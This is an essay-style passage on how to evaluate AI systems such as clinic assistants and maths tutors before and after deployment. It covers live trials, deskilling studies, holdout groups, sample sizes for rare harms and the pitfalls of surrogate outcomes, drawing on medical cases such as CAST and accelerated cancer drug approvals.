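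Privacy limits the method further. Removing names isn't always enough, because a rare illness, a job and a village can together identify someone. Patients may also refuse consent. At Penda, Korom and colleagues could use only 78% of eligible visits, because the other patients hadn't given the general consent that covers research. If people with embarrassing or stigmatised conditions refuse more often, the sample will underrepresent the conversations where tact matters most. Agweyu and colleagues can't publish full patient records, so outsiders will have to check their work with a reduced dataset. The AI companies' new agreements with evaluators have the same gap, since METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data.

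The clinics could let the evaluator work on clinic computers, so that the messages stay there and the evaluator takes away only the counts. They should tell patients in plain language how their messages will be used, let them opt out, and report how many did. An evaluator who can't get real messages could have clinicians write new ones modelled on them, though these would again be a little tidier than real ones.

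### The objection that live tests are slow and narrow

AI developers often object that live trials test products nobody uses any more. The Penda trial, for example, tested GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025, and NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) dates its publication to June 26, 2026. By then OpenAI had long since replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. Agweyu and colleagues describe the result as a snapshot of a particular time. The trial also took place in one private network in and around one city, with better record-keeping than many clinics have.

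The testing itself was fairly quick. The team enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks. Most of the 14 months between the first patient and publication went on analysis, writing and peer review. The decision to make a system the default doesn't have to wait for publication. If the clinics agree on the analysis in advance, the evaluator could give them a result within weeks of the last follow-up call. Benchmarks are also open to the criticism that they are too narrow, since they don't test a system in any clinic.

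Tests that are easier to run than live trials have been wrong in ways that would change a decision. Maintainers would reject about half of the code that passed automatic tests, developers felt faster while working more slowly, and Penda's pre-launch testing missed the slow replies. Live trials can mislead too, as METR's second one did when developers held back their best tasks, so it is worth checking which people and tasks are missing from a trial. But these gaps don't make benchmarks any better at predicting how people will behave.

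The clinics can keep the cost down by testing in stages. An assistant that fails on fixed questions or with recruited users shouldn't go any further, unless the vendor can show that the format caused the failure, as when a model picks the wrong multiple-choice answer but gives sound written advice. Passing should only qualify it for the next test, because only live use can show whether patients with urgent symptoms come in.

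## Measuring outcomes that appear months later

The Penda trial followed each patient for two weeks, which is long enough to see whether an infection clears up but too short to see whether clinicians who rely on the tool get worse at diagnosing without it. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that harms such as loss of skill and emotional dependence build up over months of use. Yet only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release, according to a finding they cite.

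### From a suspected mechanism to an outcome and a date

No study can measure everything, so the evaluator has to start with a guess about how the system could do harm. Suppose a school authority wants to make an AI maths tutor the default for homework, and worries that pupils will copy its answers and get less practice. Homework marks would probably go up even if this happened, but a test on new problems would reveal the harm if pupils took it without the tutor, after enough time to forget what they had learned.

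*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models this kind of loss for people who use AI to judge whether evidence supports a claim. In the model, people retain a rule mainly by applying it themselves. If they can copy the AI's verdict, they apply the rule less often and their memory of it fades, though they still do well while they have the AI. An assistant that is always right could therefore teach people less than one known to make mistakes, because they have less reason to check it. Trattner has only simulated the model, but evaluators can use it to decide what to look for.

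The choice of test date matters as much as the choice of outcome. A test given minutes after pupils lose access to the tutor may partly measure their annoyance, which could pass by the next day. A test two years later would mix the tutor's effect with the effects of two years of other teaching, and many pupils would have left. The authority could test at the end of the first term and again six months later, and name the later test as its primary outcome.

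| System | Suspected harm | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor | Pupils copy answers and practise less | Score on new problems, supervised and without AI | End of term, then six months later |
| Clinic assistant | Patients wait when they need urgent care | Emergency admission or death | 30 days after the contact |
| Clinic assistant | Nurses who only check its advice lose practice | Unaided verdicts on recorded calls | Every three months for a year |
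| AI support for reading mammograms | Radiologists overlook fast-growing cancers | Cancers that appear between screenings | About two years |

### Testing people without the AI

When the outcome is a skill, the evaluator has to test people without the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a protocol that would also suit the maths tutor. The test comes after a delay and uses new problems, because people can remember an answer without understanding it. The evaluator specifies which other resources people may use. Every group takes the same tests, since taking a test is itself practice.

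The choice of comparison group can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the authority randomly divides pupils into three groups and tests them six months later without AI. Pupils who practised with the tutor score 60%, those who did the same practice without it score 65%, and those who had no extra practice score 50%. The tutor taught them something, but less than ordinary homework would have. Since the tutor would replace ordinary homework, the decision should be based on the 5-point loss.

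Now suppose the tutor group would have scored 80% with the tutor's help. The drop from 80% to 60% without it only shows how much the tutor helps while pupils have it, so it isn't evidence of lost skill. A pupil who gives up a calculator also gets slower at long division, even if the calculator did not harm the pupil's skill.

### What studies of learning have found

The best-known trial tested pupils in the same session in which they used the AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, had nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practise maths with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a GPT-4 tutor designed to give hints instead of answers, or their usual textbooks. The trial ran over four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Practice grades were 48% higher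 with the plain chatbot than with textbooks, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the exam that followed, which pupils took without AI, the plain chatbot group's grades were 17% lower than the textbook group's, while the tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

This is good evidence that practising with a machine that gives answers leaves pupils knowing less at the end of the lesson, but it doesn't show what happens by the summer. The gap could grow if later topics build on the missed one, or close when the teacher goes over the material again.

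The delay was just as short in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. About half could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these final fraction problems, while those who had worked alone solved 74%.

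That 17-point gap was probably too large. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but anyone with AI could reach three by asking it for the answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the comparison group lost far more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap was 6 points (71% against 77%). In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, it was 13 points.

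In the second experiment, people who said they had asked mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. They chose how to use the AI, so the difference could reflect the kind of person who asks for answers. Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effects persist for hours or days.

In a Stanford review published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Only ten of the 52 involved American school pupils or their teachers, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand material than to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. In two American trials, one with 211 undergraduates and one with 58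 high-school students, gains from AI were still present three days to a week later.

An early result can mislead evaluators. In one study in the review, personalised AI messages slightly improved students' midterm results in a large online course in Türkiye but did not significantly improve their final exam scores. The messages also led more students to sit the final, and if these students were weaker, they may have lowered the average. Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers haven't yet shown whether AI tools produce lasting gains.

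A buyer may come across much more positive summaries. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) describes Patrick O'Neill's audit of 14 analyses, each of which had combined many studies and found that AI improved learning. O'Neill judged that all 14 failed basic standards. One had pooled a study of primary-school physical education with one of simulations for medical students.

The evidence covering periods of years comes from studies without random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on the screen. The time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

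Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. If students had originally got 60% of the word problems right, these changes would bring that to about 53% with supervision and 74% without. A college that looked only at unsupervised tests would conclude that its students were learning more.

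A new curriculum or a weaker intake can't easily explain why results moved in opposite directions, so AI is the most likely cause. But the estimate is imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for the fall in supervised results runs from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see who used AI, and the study times came from different students than the test results. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. Eleven quarters is how long AI had been spreading, not the time between a student's practice and test.

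A study covered 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, during which AI use spread from almost nobody to about 80% of students. As it spread, homework scores rose by 18% and scores in exams without AI fell by 20%, according to Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*. Trattner reports that the study also estimated worse entrance exam results. These estimates assume that students who took up AI early would otherwise have progressed like those who took it up later. That could be wrong if students turned to AI because they were already falling behind.

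The case against letting pupils copy answers is therefore fairly strong. Much less is known about what a particular hint-giving tutor does to pupils' skills after six months, so the school authority would have to find out for itself. It should also measure outcomes for people who never use the system. Walker and colleagues report that when secondary teachers in Türkiye got an AI support tool, their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told the students that their teachers were using AI.

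### Whether doctors lose skill

The most widely discussed evidence of lost skill among professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for, among other things, adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out such growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

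There are several other possible explanations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients examined without AI after its introduction may not have been chosen at random. If doctors tended to use AI on patients likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal changes and other trends over time.

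Men made up 38% of patients before the AI was introduced and 45% afterwards. Because men are more likely to have adenomas, this change alone would probably have raised the detection rate.

Later studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' results before and after AI were almost the same.

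This result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial also had no group of doctors who never used AI. Trainees normally improve with practice, which could have offset a loss caused by AI. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

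A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. But according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, it took place at a single centre and the system's developers were on the research team. Budzyń and colleagues have called their own study hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

A better study would randomly choose which doctors get the AI and regularly test everyone without it. To have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the study would need about 1,100 unaided colonoscopies per group, and more once the evaluator accounts for the similarity among each doctor's results. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with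 and without it. The clinics could do this by giving their nurses 40 recorded calls to judge without the assistant every three months. These sessions would also keep the nurses in practice, which could hide a loss of skill the assistant would otherwise cause, though the clinics would presumably welcome that.

### A screening trial that waited for the outcome

The clearest example of researchers following an early gain through to a later outcome comes from breast screening. An AI system that helps radiologists find more cancers does not necessarily benefit the women screened, because some of the extra cancers may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A more informative measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These include cancers that the screening missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards.

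In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported this outcome from a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Earlier results showed that the AI-supported process cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

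| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial had allowed for a rate up to 20% higher, so AI-supported reading passed its non-inferiority test. This establishes that the programme could save radiologists a lot of time without a large increase in interval cancers. Chance could easily explain the difference of 11 interval cancers, so the trial doesn't establish that AI prevents them.

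The rise in sensitivity also needs careful reading, because sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that radiologists found at screening. It goes up whenever they find more cancers, including harmless ones. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Longer follow-up could help distinguish these cases. The trial also couldn't show whether fewer women die, or whether radiologists who get used to the AI read mammograms less well without it.

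This long wait was worthwhile because the researchers assigned women at random, kept a group without AI, and chose an outcome that doctors would record even if a woman never returned to the screening clinic.

### When a system changes the outcome it predicts

Many AI systems affect the event they predict, whereas reading a mammogram doesn't change whether a woman already has cancer. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model without showing staff the alerts, and 200 of every 1,000 flagged patients develop sepsis. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and staff treat flagged patients early enough to prevent half of those cases. Because the alerts helped prevent sepsis, only 100 of every 1,000 flagged patients now develop it, and the model's positive predictive value falls from 20% to 10%. If the vendor retrained the model on the new records, it might learn that these patients are safe and stop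 flagging them.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If an AI system predicts that a pupil will fail maths, the school may move the pupil to a class that covers less of the syllabus. The pupil then fails, and the system appears accurate.

Comparing results before and after launch doesn't isolate an AI system's effect, because other things change as well. For example, sepsis might fall from 4% to 3% of patients in the year after a hospital introduces AI sepsis alerts. If it fell from 4% to 3.2% at similar hospitals without the alerts, the alerts probably accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of the drop.

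A holdout group, made up of people or sites chosen at random to go without the system after everyone else gets it, fixes both problems. Suppose the hospital flags 10,000 patients a year and hides the alerts for a random 500 of them, who get ordinary care. If 20% of those 500 develop sepsis, matching the rate in the silent run, the model still identifies high-risk patients. If 10% of the other flagged patients develop it, the alerts prevent about 10 cases per 100 flagged patients, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 14.

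Hiding a useful warning could let someone die, so the hospital should stop hiding alerts once their benefit is clear. Before then, nobody knows whether the alerts do more good than harm, and a small holdout is the quickest way to find out. The hospital could also hide alerts only for patients just above the cut-off, for whom a missed alert matters least, though the result would then apply only to them. If staff can't accept any holdout, the hospital group can start its wards or sites in random order, which keeps a comparison group only until the last site joins. Pilots often lose theirs when the organisers give the tool to the comparison group as a thank-you, which makes any later follow-up impossible.

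The authority should use whole schools as the comparison group, because pupils in the same class share answers. Many pupils in those schools will use ChatGPT at home anyway, so the comparison measures the effect of making the tutor the default. It can't show what would happen if pupils had no AI. That is enough for the authority, which can decide only on the default.

### Planning for dropouts and late results

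People leave long studies, often for reasons connected with the result. Suppose the authority assigns 1,000 pupils to the tutor and 1,000 to ordinary homework. Six months later, 800 of the first group and 900 of the second take the test, and 70% of those tested in each group pass. If all the missing tutor pupils would have failed and all the missing homework pupils would have passed, the pass rates for everyone assigned would be 56% and 73%. With the opposite assumption, they would be 76% and 63%. The data are therefore compatible with the tutor changing the pass rate by anything from a 17-point loss to a 13-point gain.

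The truth is almost certainly less extreme, and the authority can narrow the range by tracing some of the missing pupils. If it randomly chose 50 of the 200 missing tutor pupils, tested them at home or at their new schools, and found that 40% passed, it would estimate a pass rate of 64% for the whole tutor group. This takes more effort per pupil than the main test but is far more useful than adding new volunteers. An outcome that is already recorded for everyone, such as a national exam, is better still. Pupils who stop using the tutor should stay in the tutor group for the analysis, because quitting may be one of the tutor's effects.

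Late labels can also make a new release look better than it is. A label is the finding that shows whether the system was right, and some of the clinic assistant's labels take months to arrive. Suppose the clinics discover half of the assistant's missed urgent cases within a week, 80% within a month, and all of them within three months. If they compared a release that went live last week with one from the spring, the new release would seem to miss half as many cases even if the two were equally good. The clinics should compare releases after the same length of follow-up, for example by counting only misses found within 30 days of the contact, and wait 30 days before judging the new one.

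The clinics also tend to learn about some mistakes sooner than others. When the assistant tells a patient to come in, a doctor examines the patient that day and the clinics soon know whether the advice was right. When it tells a patient to wait, the clinics may learn of a mistake only if the patient ends up in hospital, and may never learn of it if that hospital is elsewhere. Early figures are therefore misleading, because they contain most of the false alarms and few of the missed cases. The clinics can correct for this by having a nurse phone a random 5% of patients who were told to wait. If the nurse found 10 missed cases, the clinics could estimate about 200 in total.

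Automatic monitoring of incoming messages gives useful early warning but can't replace labels. If a new virus made an ordinary cough more dangerous, patients might describe it in the same words as before. The monitoring would then detect no change, even though the assistant's advice to wait had become wrong.

### How many people it takes to rule out a rare harm

Evaluators must also decide how many people to follow. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, the chance that a study of 30,000 users contains no case is (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5%. So if evaluators follow 30,000 people throughout and see no cases, they can rule out rates above about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. They can't rule out rates at or just below that, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 10,000 people harmed among 100 million default users. In general, when a study finds no cases, the upper limit on the rate at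 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of people followed.

| People followed throughout | People to enrol if half drop out | Highest rate that no cases still allows | Cases among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 600,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

The figures in the second column hold only if people who come to harm are as likely to stay in the study as everyone else. They may be less likely to stay after something like a mental health crisis. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a study that enrolled 60,000 people would include about six harmed users. If only one in five of them stayed, the study would have about a 30% chance of recording no cases, instead of 5%.

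Most serious harms also happen to people who don't use AI, so evaluators need much larger studies to detect an increase. If one person in 10,000 has a psychiatric emergency during the study period anyway, they would need about 315,000 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting that an AI system doubles the rate. Hardly any developer will run a study that large before release.

A holdout group after release could be big enough to detect a doubling of the risk. If a developer kept 1% of 100 million users on the old version, it would expect about 100 emergencies in that group of one million, and the count would usually fall between 80 and 120. If the new version doubled the risk, everyone else would have about 200 emergencies per million, too large a difference to be chance. The developer would still have to find out who had an emergency, and a chatbot company usually has no access to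 medical records. A public health service that made an assistant the default for its patients would have both enough patients and their records.

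## Using early measures in place of late outcomes

A holdout group produces results only after release, but the people running a gate have to decide beforehand. They often rely on an early surrogate measure instead, as technology companies constantly do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically for between three days and three months, although the companies care most about quarterly or annual results. They can't wait a year for each experiment, so they extrapolate from the early results.

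### Prentice's criterion

An early measure can correlate with the late outcome and still be a poor surrogate for it. Satisfied patients may be healthier 90 days later only because recovering people are in a better mood, in which case making patients happier would not improve their health.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion. Once we know someone's surrogate result, learning whether they got the treatment should tell us nothing more about their late outcome. Let W be 1 for people who got the system and 0 for the comparison group, S the surrogate and Y the late outcome. The criterion is then:

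Y ⊥ W | S

The symbols mean that Y is independent of W, given S. For a late outcome that either happens or doesn't, *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) writes this as an equation that must hold for every value s of the surrogate:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, W = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, W = 0)

For example, among patients who rated their care 8 out of 10, those who used the clinic assistant and those who used the nurse line should be equally likely to be well 90 days later.

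An evaluator can check this with two regressions, as *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (2022) explains. One predicts the late outcome from the treatment alone, and the other adds the surrogate. If the criterion holds, the treatment's coefficient should drop to about zero in the second regression. Both regressions require the late outcome, so the evaluator can run them on earlier systems but not on the one awaiting a decision.

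Even a surrogate that meets the criterion can mislead someone who looks only at its average. According to *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015), a treatment can make an outcome worse even when the treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome. Suppose patients who rate their care 1, 2 or 3 have average health scores of 40, 60 and 62, whichever service they used. All patients rate the nurse line 2, while 40% rate the assistant 1 and 60% rate it 3. Switching from the nurse line to the assistant then raises the average rating from 2 to 2.2 but lowers the average health score from 60 to 53.2.

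### The surrogate index

A single early measure rarely captures everything a system does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method uses two sets of data. The past data contain the early measures and the late outcome, and the new trial contains the early measures and who got the system. The evaluator then takes four steps:

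1. In the past data, fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measures S and background facts X, such as age. This prediction, μ(S, X), is the surrogate index.
2. Run the new trial and record S and X for each participant.
3. Use the formula to calculate μ(S, X) for each participant.
4. Subtract the comparison group's average from the average of the group that got the system. The difference is the estimated late effect.

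With one early measure and a straight-line formula, the estimate is the slope from the past data multiplied by the system's effect on the measure. With a more flexible formula, step 3 would have shown the fall from 60 to 53.2 in the ratings example, because that step uses each patient's rating instead of the average.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The two groups in the trial must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must together meet Prentice's criterion, after allowing for X. Finally, people with the same S and X must have the same average late outcomes in the past data and in the trial. The evaluator can't test the last two assumptions with these data, because the trial has no late outcomes yet.

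Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. A randomized trial in Riverside had followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's late results, fitted the formula on 13,725 people in three other places, and predicted the nine-year effect from Riverside's early results.

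| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Index's estimate for nine years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index was almost exactly right, while the early effect alone was nearly twice the true figure. The result is impressive, but the task was relatively easy because the early measures included employment itself. Someone working in the first year also wouldn't have known that six quarters of data would be enough and one quarter far too little. When Athey and colleagues dropped the assumption that the early measures captured the whole effect, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

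### A failure for the clinic assistant

Suppose the clinics want to know how the assistant affects a health score that they measure after 90 days. In their past data, a 10-point rise in patient satisfaction goes with a 6-point rise in the health score. The assistant raises satisfaction by 10 points in a short trial, so the index predicts a 6-point gain in the health score.

But the assistant also leads patients to book fewer follow-up visits, which lowers their later outcome by 8 points without affecting satisfaction. The true effect is 6 − 8 = −2, so the clinics would approve a system that harms patients. Prentice's criterion fails because patients with the same satisfaction score do 8 points worse with the assistant than with the nurse line. A larger trial wouldn't fix this, because it might narrow the 95% confidence interval to between 5 and 7, but that interval would account only for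 chance and not for the effect of the missed visits.

Adding follow-up visits to the index could make its error larger, because sicker patients tend to have more visits. If the assistant cuts visits by 0.4 per patient and each visit is worth 20 points, the true effect is 0.6 × 10 − 20 × 0.4 = −2 points. But the past data might show a score 5 points lower for each extra visit, even though the visits help. The index would then count the missed visits as a benefit and predict 6 + 5 × 0.4 = 8 points, which is further from the truth than the 6 points predicted without visits.

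Satisfaction has a similar problem if recovering patients are happier anyway. Hidden common causes like this can make surrogate-based estimates too high, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). The experts in the workshop preferred to learn the formula from past experiments rather than ordinary records. The clinics could do this if they had earlier trials that offered follow-up visits to randomly chosen patients.

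They can also work out how much unmeasured harm would change the decision. Here, more than 6 points would turn the predicted gain into a loss. If the clinics' doctors can name a plausible source of that much harm, such as missed follow-ups, the clinics should measure it before relying on the index.

### Fewer irregular heartbeats and more deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic case of a surrogate that failed. Heart-attack survivors with extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so it was reasonable to hope that drugs that suppress those beats would save lives.

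*Preliminary report* (1989) describes a trial in which investigators first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 patients (75%), whom the investigators then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with these two drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, reported in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died, which is about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 people treated.

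Everyone in the randomized comparison had already done well on the surrogate measure. Measuring heartbeats more accurately, or in more patients, would have made doctors more confident in drugs that were killing people. The trial revealed the harm because it compared deaths among patients taking the drugs with deaths in a placebo group.

The result doesn't establish how these drugs affect other patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to other kinds of structural heart disease without relevant data. When a surrogate fails in one population, that is a strong reason for caution in others, but it doesn't prove that the treatment harms them.

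### Cancer drugs approved early

Accelerated approval gives a better idea of how often surrogates mislead than a single failure can, because the FDA has used it for many drugs since 1992. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

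In *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (Maestro Database, 2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 cancer drug approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Nineteen (41%) had not improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, and seven (15%) had no result yet. The other 20 (43%) had a demonstrated benefit.

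*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers all 166 accelerated cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had become full approvals, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the full approvals showed longer survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

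*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that early access gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three of the 90 approvals studied accounted for 68% of the gain. Requiring survival data first would have delayed those three, but more than half of the patients who got early access received a drug with no demonstrated survival benefit.

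A gate for AI can borrow two precautions from this record:

- The follow-up has to measure the late outcome itself. In the study by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 29 of 48 conversions to full approval relied on surrogate measures again.
- The follow-up trial should start before approval. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a confirmatory trial already under way took a median of 2.8 years to reach full approval, against 5.6 years for the others. Some of the gap may exist because companies start trials sooner for drugs they believe in.

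People with advanced cancer and few options may reasonably accept a drug that has less than an even chance of helping. The clinics' patients already have a nurse line that works, so the clinics should require stronger evidence for a surrogate than the FDA does for such drugs.

### Long experiments at technology companies

In 2015, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang published Google's research on ad blindness, in which users of its search engine learn to ignore advertisements. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effects of changing the number of ads rose steeply at first and then levelled off, roughly following an exponential curve. On mobile phones, the effect of this learning on users' behaviour was still growing after many weeks.

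A short test can therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% at once, but users gradually learn to ignore them, which eventually takes 8 percentage points off that gain. If half of the remaining loss occurs each month, revenue will be 3.8% above its original level after a week and 2.9% below it after six months.

Some real experiments have reversed in this way:

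| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent users only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook turned off some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group | After one month, impressions were up about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in a holdout group |

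The workshop experts considered such reversals rare, and thought the literature exaggerates them because they make good stories. Netflix researchers compared decisions at two weeks and two months for 200 experiments and found that 95% would have been the same. Microsoft researchers found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

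This is reassuring for routine product changes, but less so for AI systems. The experts expected more reversals when a change affects the quality of content, and a chatbot's tone is much closer to content quality than to the colour of a button. Companies also tend to stop bad experiments early, so they have fewer long-run results for changes that did badly. And it is easier to make the right decision than to estimate the size of an effect correctly. GAIN's raw early effect had the right sign, but its size would have misled anyone weighing the programme's benefits against its cost.

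A more basic problem is that these companies usually want to predict future use, so if a chatbot makes people dependent on it, six months of heavy use would look like a success. User ratings of the GPT-4o update had the same weakness, and collecting them for longer wouldn't have fixed it.

### When to rely on a surrogate

Drug regulators already distinguish between surrogates by how well researchers have tested them. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) explains that a fully validated surrogate can support full approval, while one that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit can support accelerated approval. A gate for AI could use a similar rule:

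| What the surrogate can support | What the evaluator must show |
|---|---|
| Default use | Several randomized trials of similar systems, with similar users, measured both the surrogate and the late outcome. The range of late effects they imply for the new system stays within the pass mark. Nobody trained or tuned the system to improve the surrogate. |
| Limited release | There is a good reason, backed by past data, to expect the surrogate to predict the late outcome. The evaluator has measured the most plausible harmful routes around it. Staff can catch and correct mistakes, and a randomized trial of the late outcome is already running. |
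| Only stopping a release | The surrogate measures a harm or an early warning of one, but fails either set of conditions above. |

Suppose eight earlier trials of similar assistants measured both satisfaction and the 90-day health score. The surrogate index predicted the health effect correctly on average, but its errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the index predicts a gain of 6, the prediction interval used earlier for a new hospital would put the true effect between about 2.2 and 9.8. If the pass mark is no loss of health, the index could support default use. With only three earlier trials and the same spread, the interval would be −1.5 to 13.5, which includes a loss, so the index could support a limited release at most.

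The calculation works only if the new system resembles the old ones. An assistant that was the first to discourage follow-up visits would be 8 points worse than predicted, more than five standard deviations outside past experience. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar danger when companies optimise a surrogate directly. If people who are active after seven days tend to stay, a company could send everyone a notification on day seven. The surrogate would improve, but it might no longer predict whether people stay.

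Stopping a release needs less evidence because it can be a short pause while someone investigates. But the early measure should be a sign of harm, such as missed urgent cases or patients failing to book a follow-up. A fall in use alone shouldn't stop a release. If it did, Facebook would have abandoned its better notifications, and YouTube would have gone back to promoting trashy videos.

### Signals while outcomes are missing

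After a limited release, the clinics still have to wait 90 days for each patient's health score. In the meantime, they can watch proxy signals, which are indirect signs that something may have changed. Solozobov (2026) lists seven kinds in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. The table applies them to the assistant.

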